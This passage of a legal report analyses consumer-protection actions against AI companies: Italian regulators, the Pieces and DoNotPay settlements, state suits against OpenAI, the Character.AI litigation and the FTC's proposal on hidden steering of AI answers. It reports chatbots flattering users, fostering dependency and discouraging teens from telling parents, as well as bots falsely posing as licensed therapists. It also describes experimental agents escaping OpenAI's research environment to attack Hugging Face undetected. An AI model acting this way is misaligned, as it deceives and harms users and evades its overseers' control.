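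AGCOM argued that a chatbot does the work of a search engine because it consults many websites and combines the results into one answer. It cited a recital in the EU's AI Act, according to which providers may offer AI systems as intermediary services and regulators should read the Digital Services Act in a technology-neutral way. It also pointed to the "Search" button in DeepSeek's chat window. It used almost the same paragraphs about NOVA AI, which mainly gives access to other companies' models, but did not point to any search feature.

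The AGCM replied that searching was optional. In December 2025 it typed "how are you?" in Italian into Google and got results about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The AGCM added that a search engine under the Digital Services Act must first be an intermediary, a service that transmits, caches or hosts information, and that AGCOM had not shown this. Finally, it argued that however a chatbot is classified, the act leaves consumer law intact, and the Italian Consumer Code gives the AGCM sole power over unfair commercial practices, even when the same conduct breaks the rules of a particular sector.

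The last argument, about consumer law, is the most persuasive because it would still apply to a chatbot that searched the web for every answer. The greeting test would prove much less about such a chatbot. PPC Land describes the dispute as resolved in the AGCM's favour, but the AGCM was ruling on its own powers. AGCOM reserved the right to bring cases on the same evidence and called for a new agreement on who does what.

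Both regulators relied on technology-neutral laws, so neutrality could not be used to decide which of them should act. Neither based its claim on the AI Act's duties for AI companies. According to BDK Advokati, that act would not have required DeepSeek or ScaleUp to warn users about hallucinations.

### Error rates for hospital summaries

The two American companies had volunteered claims about accuracy. Pieces Technologies, of Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were using it, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than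 1 per 100,000 (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

Those two figures are equal. Neither means much unless the reader knows what makes an error critical or severe, who looked for the errors, and what the company divided the error count by. If the rate was per summary, Pieces was claiming fewer than 54 of its 5.4 million summaries contained a severe hallucination. If it was per sentence, the number of faulty summaries could be many times higher.

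The Texas Attorney General investigated under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that, in the settlement, the state called the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they "may have violated" the act. The Attorney General's press release of 18 September 2024 was more definite, announcing that the investigation had found deceptive claims. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal, a health privacy publication, that the press release misrepresented the agreement and that the company had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right, since the reports of the settlement give neither Pieces' method nor the rate that Texas thought correct.

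For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output, it must either explain what the measurement means and how Pieces calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). It must also tell customers about the product's limitations and risks. In return, Texas gave up its claims over the figures (Holland & Knight, 2024).

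The settlement should make the next advertised figure easier to check, which would help hospitals whose staff can understand a methodology. It doesn't require the software to make fewer errors. Patients are most exposed to those errors, but the company gives its explanations to hospitals.

### An AI lawyer that no lawyer had checked

DoNotPay sold a subscription service for legal problems such as contesting parking tickets and suing in small claims court. The FTC noted that it called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised "ironclad" legal documents. The case was partly ordinary false advertising for software, but the ads were about the quality of what the AI wrote.

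In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer. According to the details quoted by Techdirt, DoNotPay had built the service from a language model, chatbot software and a connection to ChatGPT, none of which it had trained on a comprehensive, current body of law. Its employees had not tested the documents and advice from most of the legal features, and it had not hired lawyers to do so. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay had made false or misleading claims that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address, and that a subscription included certain features that it did not.

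The lack of testing was enough to support the main charge, because the FTC treats a performance claim as deceptive when the seller doesn't have adequate evidence for it. The case therefore does not show how often DoNotPay's documents were wrong.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC finalized the order in January 2025. For 20 years, the company may not claim that its service operates like a human lawyer unless it has competent and reliable evidence, such as tests by qualified people using methods the profession accepts. The same condition applies to claims about other professional work, from accounting to medicine. The company also had to pay the $193,000 and email people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 to tell them about the case.

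Two advocacy groups had asked the FTC for further requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear disclaimers that the legal advice might be inaccurate, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after each product's release. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, replying that its ban on misleading and unsupported claims addressed the conduct it had alleged.

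The FTC thus refused to require the kind of notice that the AGCM accepted as its main remedy. The remedies differed because the AGCM accused companies of disclosing too little and wanted them to disclose more, while the FTC accused DoNotPay of exaggerating and told it to stop making claims it could not prove.

### How much a warning can excuse

None of the five settlements sets a maximum error rate. On present evidence, a chatbot that is wrong once in ten answers could satisfy the AGCM with the same Italian warning as one that is wrong once in a thousand. DoNotPay could keep selling the same software under a more modest description. Deception law generally allows companies to sell a mediocre product if they describe it honestly.

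The AGCM justified the warnings partly on the ground that they help consumers choose between competing chatbots. But if every company shows much the same warning, consumers learn that all chatbots make mistakes, not which one makes the fewest. Published error rates would help them more, provided that companies calculated them in the same way. The Texas settlement does not encourage this, because Pieces must explain a measurement only if it advertises one. A cautious company might decide that it is safer to publish no figures.

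DeepSeek replied to demands for more accuracy that no AI company has found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that companies can only reduce them. The AGCM accepted this and repeated in its press release that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. This is a good argument against treating every false statement as a breach, because no general chatbot could then operate lawfully, including those that people find useful despite the errors. In its 2026 draft statement, the FTC similarly takes the view that hallucinations alone raise no issue.

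AI companies cannot remove every error, but that does not make any number of errors acceptable. DeepSeek itself plans to reduce them with better data and training. The argument that errors are unavoidable is even weaker for a chatbot with a narrow job. Aesthetify's safeguards against false claims about its doctors' qualifications were quick to add, and a notice that AI makes mistakes would have been a poor substitute.

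Consumer law may provide a basis for requiring more. The directive's general ban, which Article 20 carries into Italian law, requires professional diligence, and a court could ask whether a company had taken the reasonable precautions that others in the industry take. The Hangzhou court considered roughly that question in the case of the app that described a nonexistent college campus. The AGCM cited Article 20 in all three cases but settled them before it had to explain what diligence requires of a chatbot company.

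According to a commentary on the blog of GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, the DeepSeek decision favours a combination of warnings and technical improvements but does not bind other companies. However, two months later the AGCM accepted commitments from Mistral that contained no technical improvements. At least for now, the AGCM seems to insist only on warnings.

Telling users to always check the answers also leaves them with a lot of work. Checking a date is easy, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a landlord can keep their deposit may be asking because they cannot afford a lawyer, and they would need one to be sure of the answer. The warning helps them only if they notice it and know what to do next. The AGCM judged the new notices effective based on their wording and layout, and did not report testing them on users.

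## Lawsuits over harmful chatbot conversations

The settlements over inaccurate answers concerned what companies had promised or failed to tell customers about their chatbots. American families and state governments have also sued over the conversations themselves, including some with people who later killed themselves or others. In the largest group of cases, eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 14 October 2026 under their consumer protection laws.

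The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and designed it in ways that injure users. No court has yet decided whether they are right. The best-known ruling on harmful conversations is a preliminary one from 2025 against Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personalities. The parties settled that case before trial.

### Who is suing OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land, it brought ten counts against five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The counts include breach of the state's consumer statute, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with public health or safety). The complaint opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI calls ChatGPT "built with safety in mind" (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*),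 and Florida denies that claim in the first numbered paragraph.

The eight states that sued in October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. The suits are therefore not the result of eight independent investigations. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, describes a limited, shared pool of evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts.

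Some of the states' evidence consists of other people's allegations. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa cites lawsuits by parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and by parents who say their teenage son died from a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe. An earlier document from the Iowa Attorney General lists poisonings, hospital admissions for psychosis and "delusional spirals", citing news reports in its footnotes. These accounts gave the states good reason to investigate, but the states will need the underlying conversations and witnesses at trial.

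Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October, again under consumer law, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). British Columbia had sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts about 80 injury and state suits against the company in the US. The figure is approximate because the post's list of state suits includes one that Pennsylvania brought against Character.AI. California courts have combined many of the private cases into one coordinated proceeding.

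The FTC is also investigating, and reportedly sent demands for documents to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, on the day the eight states sued. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Zweifel-Keegan writes, citing Axios. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the demands to public concern about the most advanced models. Such demands do not accuse a company of wrongdoing. The FTC generally cannot collect civil penalties for a first breach of Section 5, whereas Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation.

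### Arizona's five counts

Arizona relies only on its consumer statute, so its suit shows most clearly how far such a law can reach. Its five counts differ considerably in strength.

**False statements about safety.** Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false claims about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its App Store age ratings. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI* puts this charge in its headline, and it is the most conventional of the five. OpenAI made these statements itself, and they were the same for everyone, so Arizona does not need to show that a chatbot's words count as statements by the company that made it.

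The conversations matter here as evidence that the marketing was false. OpenAI can reply that "built with safety in mind" describes an intention and that no reasonable person takes it as a guarantee. Specific claims, such as a 12+ age rating on an app that OpenAI says is for users 13 and over, will be harder to defend. The eight states also point to OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Those may well have been misleading, but Arizona would have to show that they were material, and probably few parents chose a homework tool because of them.

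**Undisclosed flattery and human-like design.** Arizona's second deception claim is that OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns", design features that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The alleged patterns are anthropomorphism (the chatbot writes as if it had human feelings) and sycophancy (it tends to agree with and flatter the user), which Arizona says foster dependency. The state also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

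Users know that ChatGPT is a machine, so the alleged omission concerns why it is so agreeable. A lonely user might well want to know that a chatbot was made warm to keep them talking. But Arizona would have to prove that OpenAI intended this effect, or at least knew about it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update and publicly acknowledged that it had made the model too flattering. This suggests that the company can adjust how much its models flatter people, which helps Arizona, but the acknowledgment also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI kept the tendency secret.

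**Inadequate testing and age checks.** Arizona alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by designing a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age verification. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Florida made a similar allegation in June, saying that the free version of ChatGPT had no age verification and that parents could not obtain what their children had told the chatbot, even after linking their accounts (Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026)).

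OpenAI told WNYC that it uses a tool to predict users' ages and gives them the more protective version when it is unsure. Both descriptions could be accurate, because predicting someone's age is different from verifying it. OpenAI can argue that its parental controls made the injury avoidable. That argument is weak when a family did not know a child was using ChatGPT, and it does not apply to an adult whose account no one else monitors.

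Opsahl reports that Altman told Politico society ought to tolerate some harm in return for what AI offers, and that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered that the states refuse to accept that. Altman's position is closer than Bird's to the unfairness test, which weighs harm against benefits. But a court should weigh the benefits of the specific practice being challenged. ChatGPT's usefulness to millions of people does not show what anyone gained from weak age checks. The FTC's commissioners blurred a similar distinction when they cancelled the Rytr order.

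**Unlicensed professional advice.** Arizona alleges that it is unfair to offer a product that gives "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice. Inaccurate advice can injure consumers, but the lack of a license doesn't add to the injury, since a ban on unlicensed medical practice applies even when the advice is good. A patient who gets the same answer from ChatGPT that a qualified doctor would have given is no worse off. The injury depends on how often and how badly ChatGPT's advice is wrong, and on what its users would have done without it. Someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor can be much worse off for asking ChatGPT, but for someone who cannot afford a doctor, even imperfect advice may be better than none.

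**Undisclosed security incidents.** Arizona also alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its testing environments and hiding the hacking incidents that followed. In the main incident, which did not involve chatbot conversations, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

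Arizona will have difficulty connecting this to consumers. A person choosing a chatbot might reasonably care whether the company can control its software, but that doesn't necessarily mean they would have used another chatbot had they known. Whether the problem was "hidden" will also depend on when OpenAI disclosed it, because Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite the company's own admissions about the attack.

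The other states add different claims to this core. Arkansas also sues for negligence, defective design and breach of its children's privacy statute. Montana uses its privacy law, which requires consent for design features that significantly extend a minor's use of an online service. Iowa has a separate count on testing autonomous agents and seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents because OpenAI promotes ChatGPT to them. The privacy claims may be easier to prove, since a state does not have to show that anyone was misled or harmed if the company collected a child's data without the required consent.

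### The remedies and OpenAI's answer

The states want civil penalties, damages, deletion of data and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. In June, Florida asked its court for more familiar orders, including a ban on describing ChatGPT as safe and limits on collecting minors' data (EPIC).

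Courts usually fit an order to the violation the plaintiff has proved. If OpenAI lied about safety, the obvious remedy is to make the company stop, correct the false statements and pay. An order to add age checks would follow from the claim that the existing ones are inadequate. A pause on training new models would apply to systems that no consumer has used, and it is hard to see how a judge hearing a consumer case would decide when a model was aligned well enough for training to resume. The states would be asking a court to make AI policy through a statute about trade practices, though there may be good reasons to slow such work.

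OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It listed parental controls, reminders to take breaks and ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version introduced in August 2026. It also said it wanted policies for the whole industry, not just one company. That is a reasonable request to make of a legislature, but in court a company cannot excuse a deceptive practice by showing that its competitors do the same.

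The company also told the Associated Press that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are fair evidence against the claim that ChatGPT addicts teenagers in general, but they don't tell us much about the users at the centre of the lawsuits, because a small group could spend hours a day on the chatbot without raising the average much.

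### Bots that claimed to be people

Character.AI's chatbots play characters, including celebrities, cartoon figures and self-described psychologists and doctors. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Under Florida's consumer protection statute, she also alleged that they had passed themselves off as real people and as a licensed psychotherapist.

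On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the consumer claim. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations as speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech. She allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression in it. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

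Conway did not decide whether AI output is speech, although campaigners and journalists have sometimes described her decision as a ruling that it is not. She assumed for the purposes of the motion that Garcia's allegations were true, and she might have decided differently after hearing evidence. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so there was no trial and no appeal. As a precedent, *Garcia* shows only that a claim of this kind can survive an early challenge.

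Pennsylvania later brought its own action against Character.AI over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) summarises a law firm's view that the action is a landmark example of states applying old laws to AI. According to the firm, regulators generally accept professionals who use AI as an assistant but target products that claim to replace them.

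The deception test fits these facts much better than it fits Arizona's complaint about ChatGPT's advice. "I am a licensed psychologist" is an express claim about a health service, and it is false whenever a chatbot makes it. The clinic in Hamm lost over a very similar statement, even though its doctors were real people. Character.AI's best reply is that its users know they are reading fiction, just as viewers know that an actor playing a surgeon is not a doctor. That argument would work for an adult who had set up the scene, but much less well for a distressed 14-year-old who asked whether the therapist was real and was told yes.

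### Many users, many conversations, one design

Most consumer cases begin with something a judge can read, such as a label or an advertisement. ChatGPT writes something different for each user, and the states have only some of its conversations, mainly from people who came to serious harm. The states cannot tell from that sample how often the chatbot encourages a delusion and how often it tells the user to see a doctor. OpenAI has the other conversations, so a fair estimate would probably require a court-supervised search of its logs, and reading millions of intimate conversations would raise privacy problems.

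The number of violations is equally uncertain. Suppose a court found that ChatGPT had misled 1,000 people in a state that allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If each person counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $10 million. If each misleading message counts and each person received 100, the maximum is $1 billion.

It is also unclear who the reasonable consumer is in a private conversation. A healthy adult may laugh when a chatbot calls a plan to overturn physics brilliant, while somebody at the start of a manic episode may stop sleeping to work on it. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. This helps in cases about teenagers and perhaps the older people whom Iowa has in mind. OpenAI does not target people in manic episodes, but its chatbot can reinforce their beliefs by responding to whatever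 they type. Unfairness is a better ground for such a case because it does not depend on how a reasonable consumer would read the words.

A suicide or a fatal overdose is clearly a substantial injury. But dependency, isolation and weaker critical thinking, each alleged in at least one state complaint, are closer to the emotional harm that the FTC ordinarily excludes. They also develop over months, and may do so without any single answer being harmful. If a chatbot tells a teenager every evening that it understands her better than her friends do, a court may find it hard to identify when the company broke the law.

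OpenAI has fought hardest on causation. Florida's attorney general has compared ChatGPT to a human accomplice in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. His office opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read the gunman's chats with ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had only provided information widely available online and was not responsible for the crime, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The chat transcripts can show what the gunman asked and read, but they can't establish what he would have done without ChatGPT.

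The same problem affects cases of suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people, some would have died even if every answer had been exemplary, and others may be alive because an answer helped. A count of deaths after conversations with ChatGPT therefore cannot establish how many deaths ChatGPT caused. Comparing similar users who had more and less agreeable versions of the model would give far better evidence, but OpenAI is probably the only party that could supply it.

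The states can avoid much of this argument by concentrating on deception. Arizona need only show that a safety claim was misleading and that it mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT or let their children use it, not that the chatbot caused a death. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that the practice caused injury or was likely to, and to win damages, it would have to connect the practice to actual losses. The deception counts are therefore the safest part of the states' case, but they have the least to do with the conversations.

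Challenging the chatbot's design solves the problem that each user sees different words. A court could use OpenAI's internal documents to examine once how the company trained and tested the model that every user gets. But the court would need a standard for how agreeable a chatbot may be. Some flattery is a defect, as OpenAI conceded when it withdrew its update, but a chatbot that argued with everything would be useless, and some people in distress need reassurance. A court could easily write and enforce an order to stop claiming that ChatGPT is safe, but an order to make it less sycophantic would require a way to measure sycophancy, a limit, and someone to check the company's results for each new model.

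### Free speech and platform immunity

OpenAI's public replies to the states have mostly concerned its safeguards, but companies in its position have two broader defences. One is the First Amendment, which offers little help with the marketing counts because US courts do not protect false or misleading commercial speech. A company that falsely says its product has human oversight is treated like a company that makes any other false claim about a product.

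The free-speech argument is much stronger for chatbots' answers themselves. People read them for information and ideas, and the Constitution protects readers as well as authors. American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for dangerous content. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, picked and eaten poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law, and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy.

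The comparison is imperfect because the publisher had not written the encyclopedia, whereas a chatbot's answer has no outside author. The book also gave every reader the same text, while a chatbot can adjust its answer when a user has just mentioned wanting to die. Still, a state that punishes a company because its chatbot expressed a bad idea too sympathetically is regulating content, however the statute describes it. Conway's distinction between the app's defects and the ideas in it could let claims about age checks, parental controls or the lack of break reminders avoid this problem. The distinction is harder to apply to sycophancy, which exists only in the chatbot's words.

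The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information provided by others. For example, a person defamed in a Facebook post generally has to sue whoever wrote it. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop. A chatbot composes its answers, so its maker looks like a creator in the ordinary sense of the word. The Munich court reached a comparable conclusion under German law when it held Google responsible for an overview written in its own words. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's case.

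Companies could still raise Section 230 as a defense when a chatbot mostly repeats a web page or the user's own text. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT gave the Florida gunman only widely available information could support that defense, although it is also an argument about causation. Section 230 may not cover design claims. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed how fast users were travelling, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The court reasoned that their complaint concerned the company's own product, not anybody's post. The states' emphasis on design and marketing therefore makes legal sense, even though the transcripts are more likely to shock the public.

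### When the company runs out of money

Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings. Several states had been investigating the company since Garcia's lawsuit and had identified potential violations of consumer and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They had not obtained binding orders on most of these findings before the bankruptcy.

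US bankruptcy law generally lets a state keep seeking a court order restricting a bankrupt company's conduct, but the state must claim any money alongside other creditors. If the company is liquidated, penalties that don't compensate anyone are paid after its ordinary debts. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. At $10,000 per violation, penalties for 3,200 violations would total $32 million, roughly the whole bid, without counting what the company owes lenders, suppliers or injured users.

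Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to certain features, and the attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse this. The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18 in the sale. This protects children's records but does not stop the new owner from admitting children again. An earlier consent order could have imposed lasting duties on the company, and the states could have pressed the court to make any buyer accept them.

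Penalties are also a weak deterrent for a young company that expects either to dominate its market or to fail. A fine imposed three years later matters little to founders who may have sold the business by then, and it cannot bring back a child who has died. This is an argument for rules that apply before a product reaches the public, including the statutes on companion chatbots that some states have passed.

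### Harm to people who are not customers

In all the cases over chatbot conversations, the main victim was either a user of the product or, as in a shooting, someone a user harmed. Consumer law has more trouble when the product works exactly as its customer wants and a stranger is injured.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to "undress" photographs of women and girls. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The customer who uploads a photograph may get exactly the fake nude the site promised, while the woman pictured has bought nothing, seen no advertisement and made no decision that anyone could have distorted. The deception test therefore does not cover her injury, and neither does a test that asks whether the customer could reasonably have avoided harm.

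Chiu could sue because California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act. The word "unlawful" lets a government lawyer treat a breach of almost any other law as a breach of this one. Chiu relied on laws against deepfake pornography, sharing intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Those laws made the conduct unlawful, which allowed Chiu to sue and seek remedies under the consumer statute. A state without them would have had a much weaker case.

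California's attorney general used the same statute, together with public nuisance, when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked it. California also alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, which is an ordinary false-statement claim. Arizona must fit the attack into a consumer fraud statute, so its case depends almost entirely on that statement. California can also argue that the attack endangered the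 public, whether or not anyone believed OpenAI's assurances.

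## The US proposal to treat hidden steering of AI answers as deception

In October 2026, Arizona accused OpenAI of hiding that it had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Three months earlier, the FTC had proposed a general theory of deception that could cover such concealment. Under this theory, a company probably violates Section 5 if it secretly adjusts its AI system to serve an aim its users would not expect. However, the FTC had political aims and state anti-discrimination laws in mind, not flattery.

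The FTC's commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 on 1 July 2026. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, six days later, and the public had until 31 July to comment. The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The FTC cited no case in which it or a court had applied the theory.

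### An order from the White House

The FTC took up the subject because a December 2025 executive order from President Trump gave it 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The main target was a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning the use of AI in ways that lead to discriminatory decisions about people.

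The FTC missed its March deadline by almost four months. In the meantime, Colorado had repealed and replaced the law. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, some observers had assumed that the FTC and the White House had quietly given up. The commissioners went ahead with the proposal and acknowledged in it that Colorado had revised its law.

In the announcement by the FTC (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson said public comments would help the agency write a final policy that advances the president's goal of American dominance in AI. That is an unusual aim for a statement about deceiving consumers, but it doesn't make the legal reasoning wrong. A court could accept the FTC's account of deception and still reject what it said about Colorado.

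### From advertising to liability

The FTC first argues that because AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, they represent "explicitly and implicitly" that the systems aim to produce the best output possible given the limits of technology and resources. Its evidence includes xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". This alleged promise concerns what the company is trying to do, so a wrong answer does not break it.

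The FTC also argues that people reasonably rely on this promise. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary with page references, reports that the FTC cited one AI developer's finding that users accept answers without checking them over 90% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because somebody who asks for a birthday message has nothing to check, and others may skip checking because they are in a hurry. The FTC needs to know what users believe about how the company built the system, and it can't learn that from how often they check answers.

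A company then misleads these users if it secretly steers its system towards something else. The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The developer's reason does not matter, whether it is acting on its own political views, responding to public pressure over a sensitive topic or trying to obey a state law.

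The deception must also be material. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains that, in the FTC's view, customers may not get the product they paid for and may depend on answers that are deliberately worse than the technology allows. The FTC accepts that AI systems legitimately balance accuracy against other goals, such as brevity and clarity, and that people sometimes ask for untrue output, such as a story. It conceded in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

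Finally, the FTC would let a company avoid liability by clearly notifying users that its system is designed to "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". The further the system departs from what people would expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be, and boilerplate is unlikely to be enough. The FTC said little about what a sufficient notice would look like.

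The theory goes further than the FTC's earlier AI cases, which concerned what companies told customers. DoNotPay advertised a robot lawyer, and other companies made claims about facial recognition, weapons scanners or how much money customers would earn. In each case the company could comply by dropping the claim. Here, the FTC partly derives the promise of accuracy from "the inherent nature" of AI products, so a company that deleted every advertising claim from its website would apparently still be making the promise, and would have to change the model or publish a notice.

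### Why hallucinations are exempt

The FTC wrote that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5" because they result from "technological and resource limitations", not from a decision to pursue aims that users would not expect. The Italian authority took nearly the opposite approach when it accused three chatbot companies of failing to warn users about hallucinations.

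Suppose a student asks a chatbot how many people died in a famine and gets a figure that is far too low. The error may be accidental, or the developer may have trained the model to play down the famine. The student is equally misled either way, but only the second case would be deception under the FTC's theory. That is a strange result for an effect-based test, which normally ignores the reason for a false statement.

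The FTC's reasoning is consistent only because the alleged deception is the company's implied promise about its aims, not the AI's answer. To win such a case, the FTC would have to prove what the company was trying to do. Most of the evidence would be in training instructions and internal messages, which, unlike advertisements, are not public, so the FTC would usually need an investigation or a whistleblower to tell steering from error.

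The exemption may also shrink. In a joint comment against the proposal, 21 attorneys general led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) warned that hallucinations may eventually become "abatable", so that any that remain would reflect developers' design choices. Some arguably already do. For example, a company might train its model to guess confidently instead of admitting ignorance because users rate confident answers more highly. The company would then be putting its ratings ahead of accuracy without telling anyone, which seems much like hidden steering.

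### A hiring tool, adjusted

An example illustrates the dispute over state law. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and 500 men and 500 women apply. The software recommends 150 of the men (30%) and 90 of the women (18%). The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign of discrimination. The developer finds that the software marks people down for career breaks, which more of the women have taken. The developer removes that factor without telling the employer, and the software now recommends 140 men (28%) and 120 women (24%), a ratio of about 86%.

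On the FTC's reading, the employer asked for the applicants who would do the job best. If career breaks helped predict job performance, the developer has deliberately made the ranking worse to serve an aim the employer never chose, and has hidden the change. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's note *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the FTC's underlying worry as a company steering its model away from a correct answer without telling users.

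The attorneys general would say that the employer got what it paid for, because most customers expect a product to comply with the law. A hiring tool that rejects qualified people because they belong to a protected group could itself be deceptive if the developer sold it for lawful screening. The attorneys general cite a company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age.

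Which reading is right about this software depends on what career breaks predict. The developer probably trained the software on past appraisals. If managers used to mark down people who had taken time off, regardless of the quality of their work, then removing the factor makes the software worse at predicting appraisals but better at predicting the quality of work. The customer wanted to predict the quality of work, so in that case the adjustment improved the product. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, a statement by consumer lawyers, argues more generally that the FTC is wrong to assume that reducing bias makes a system less accurate.

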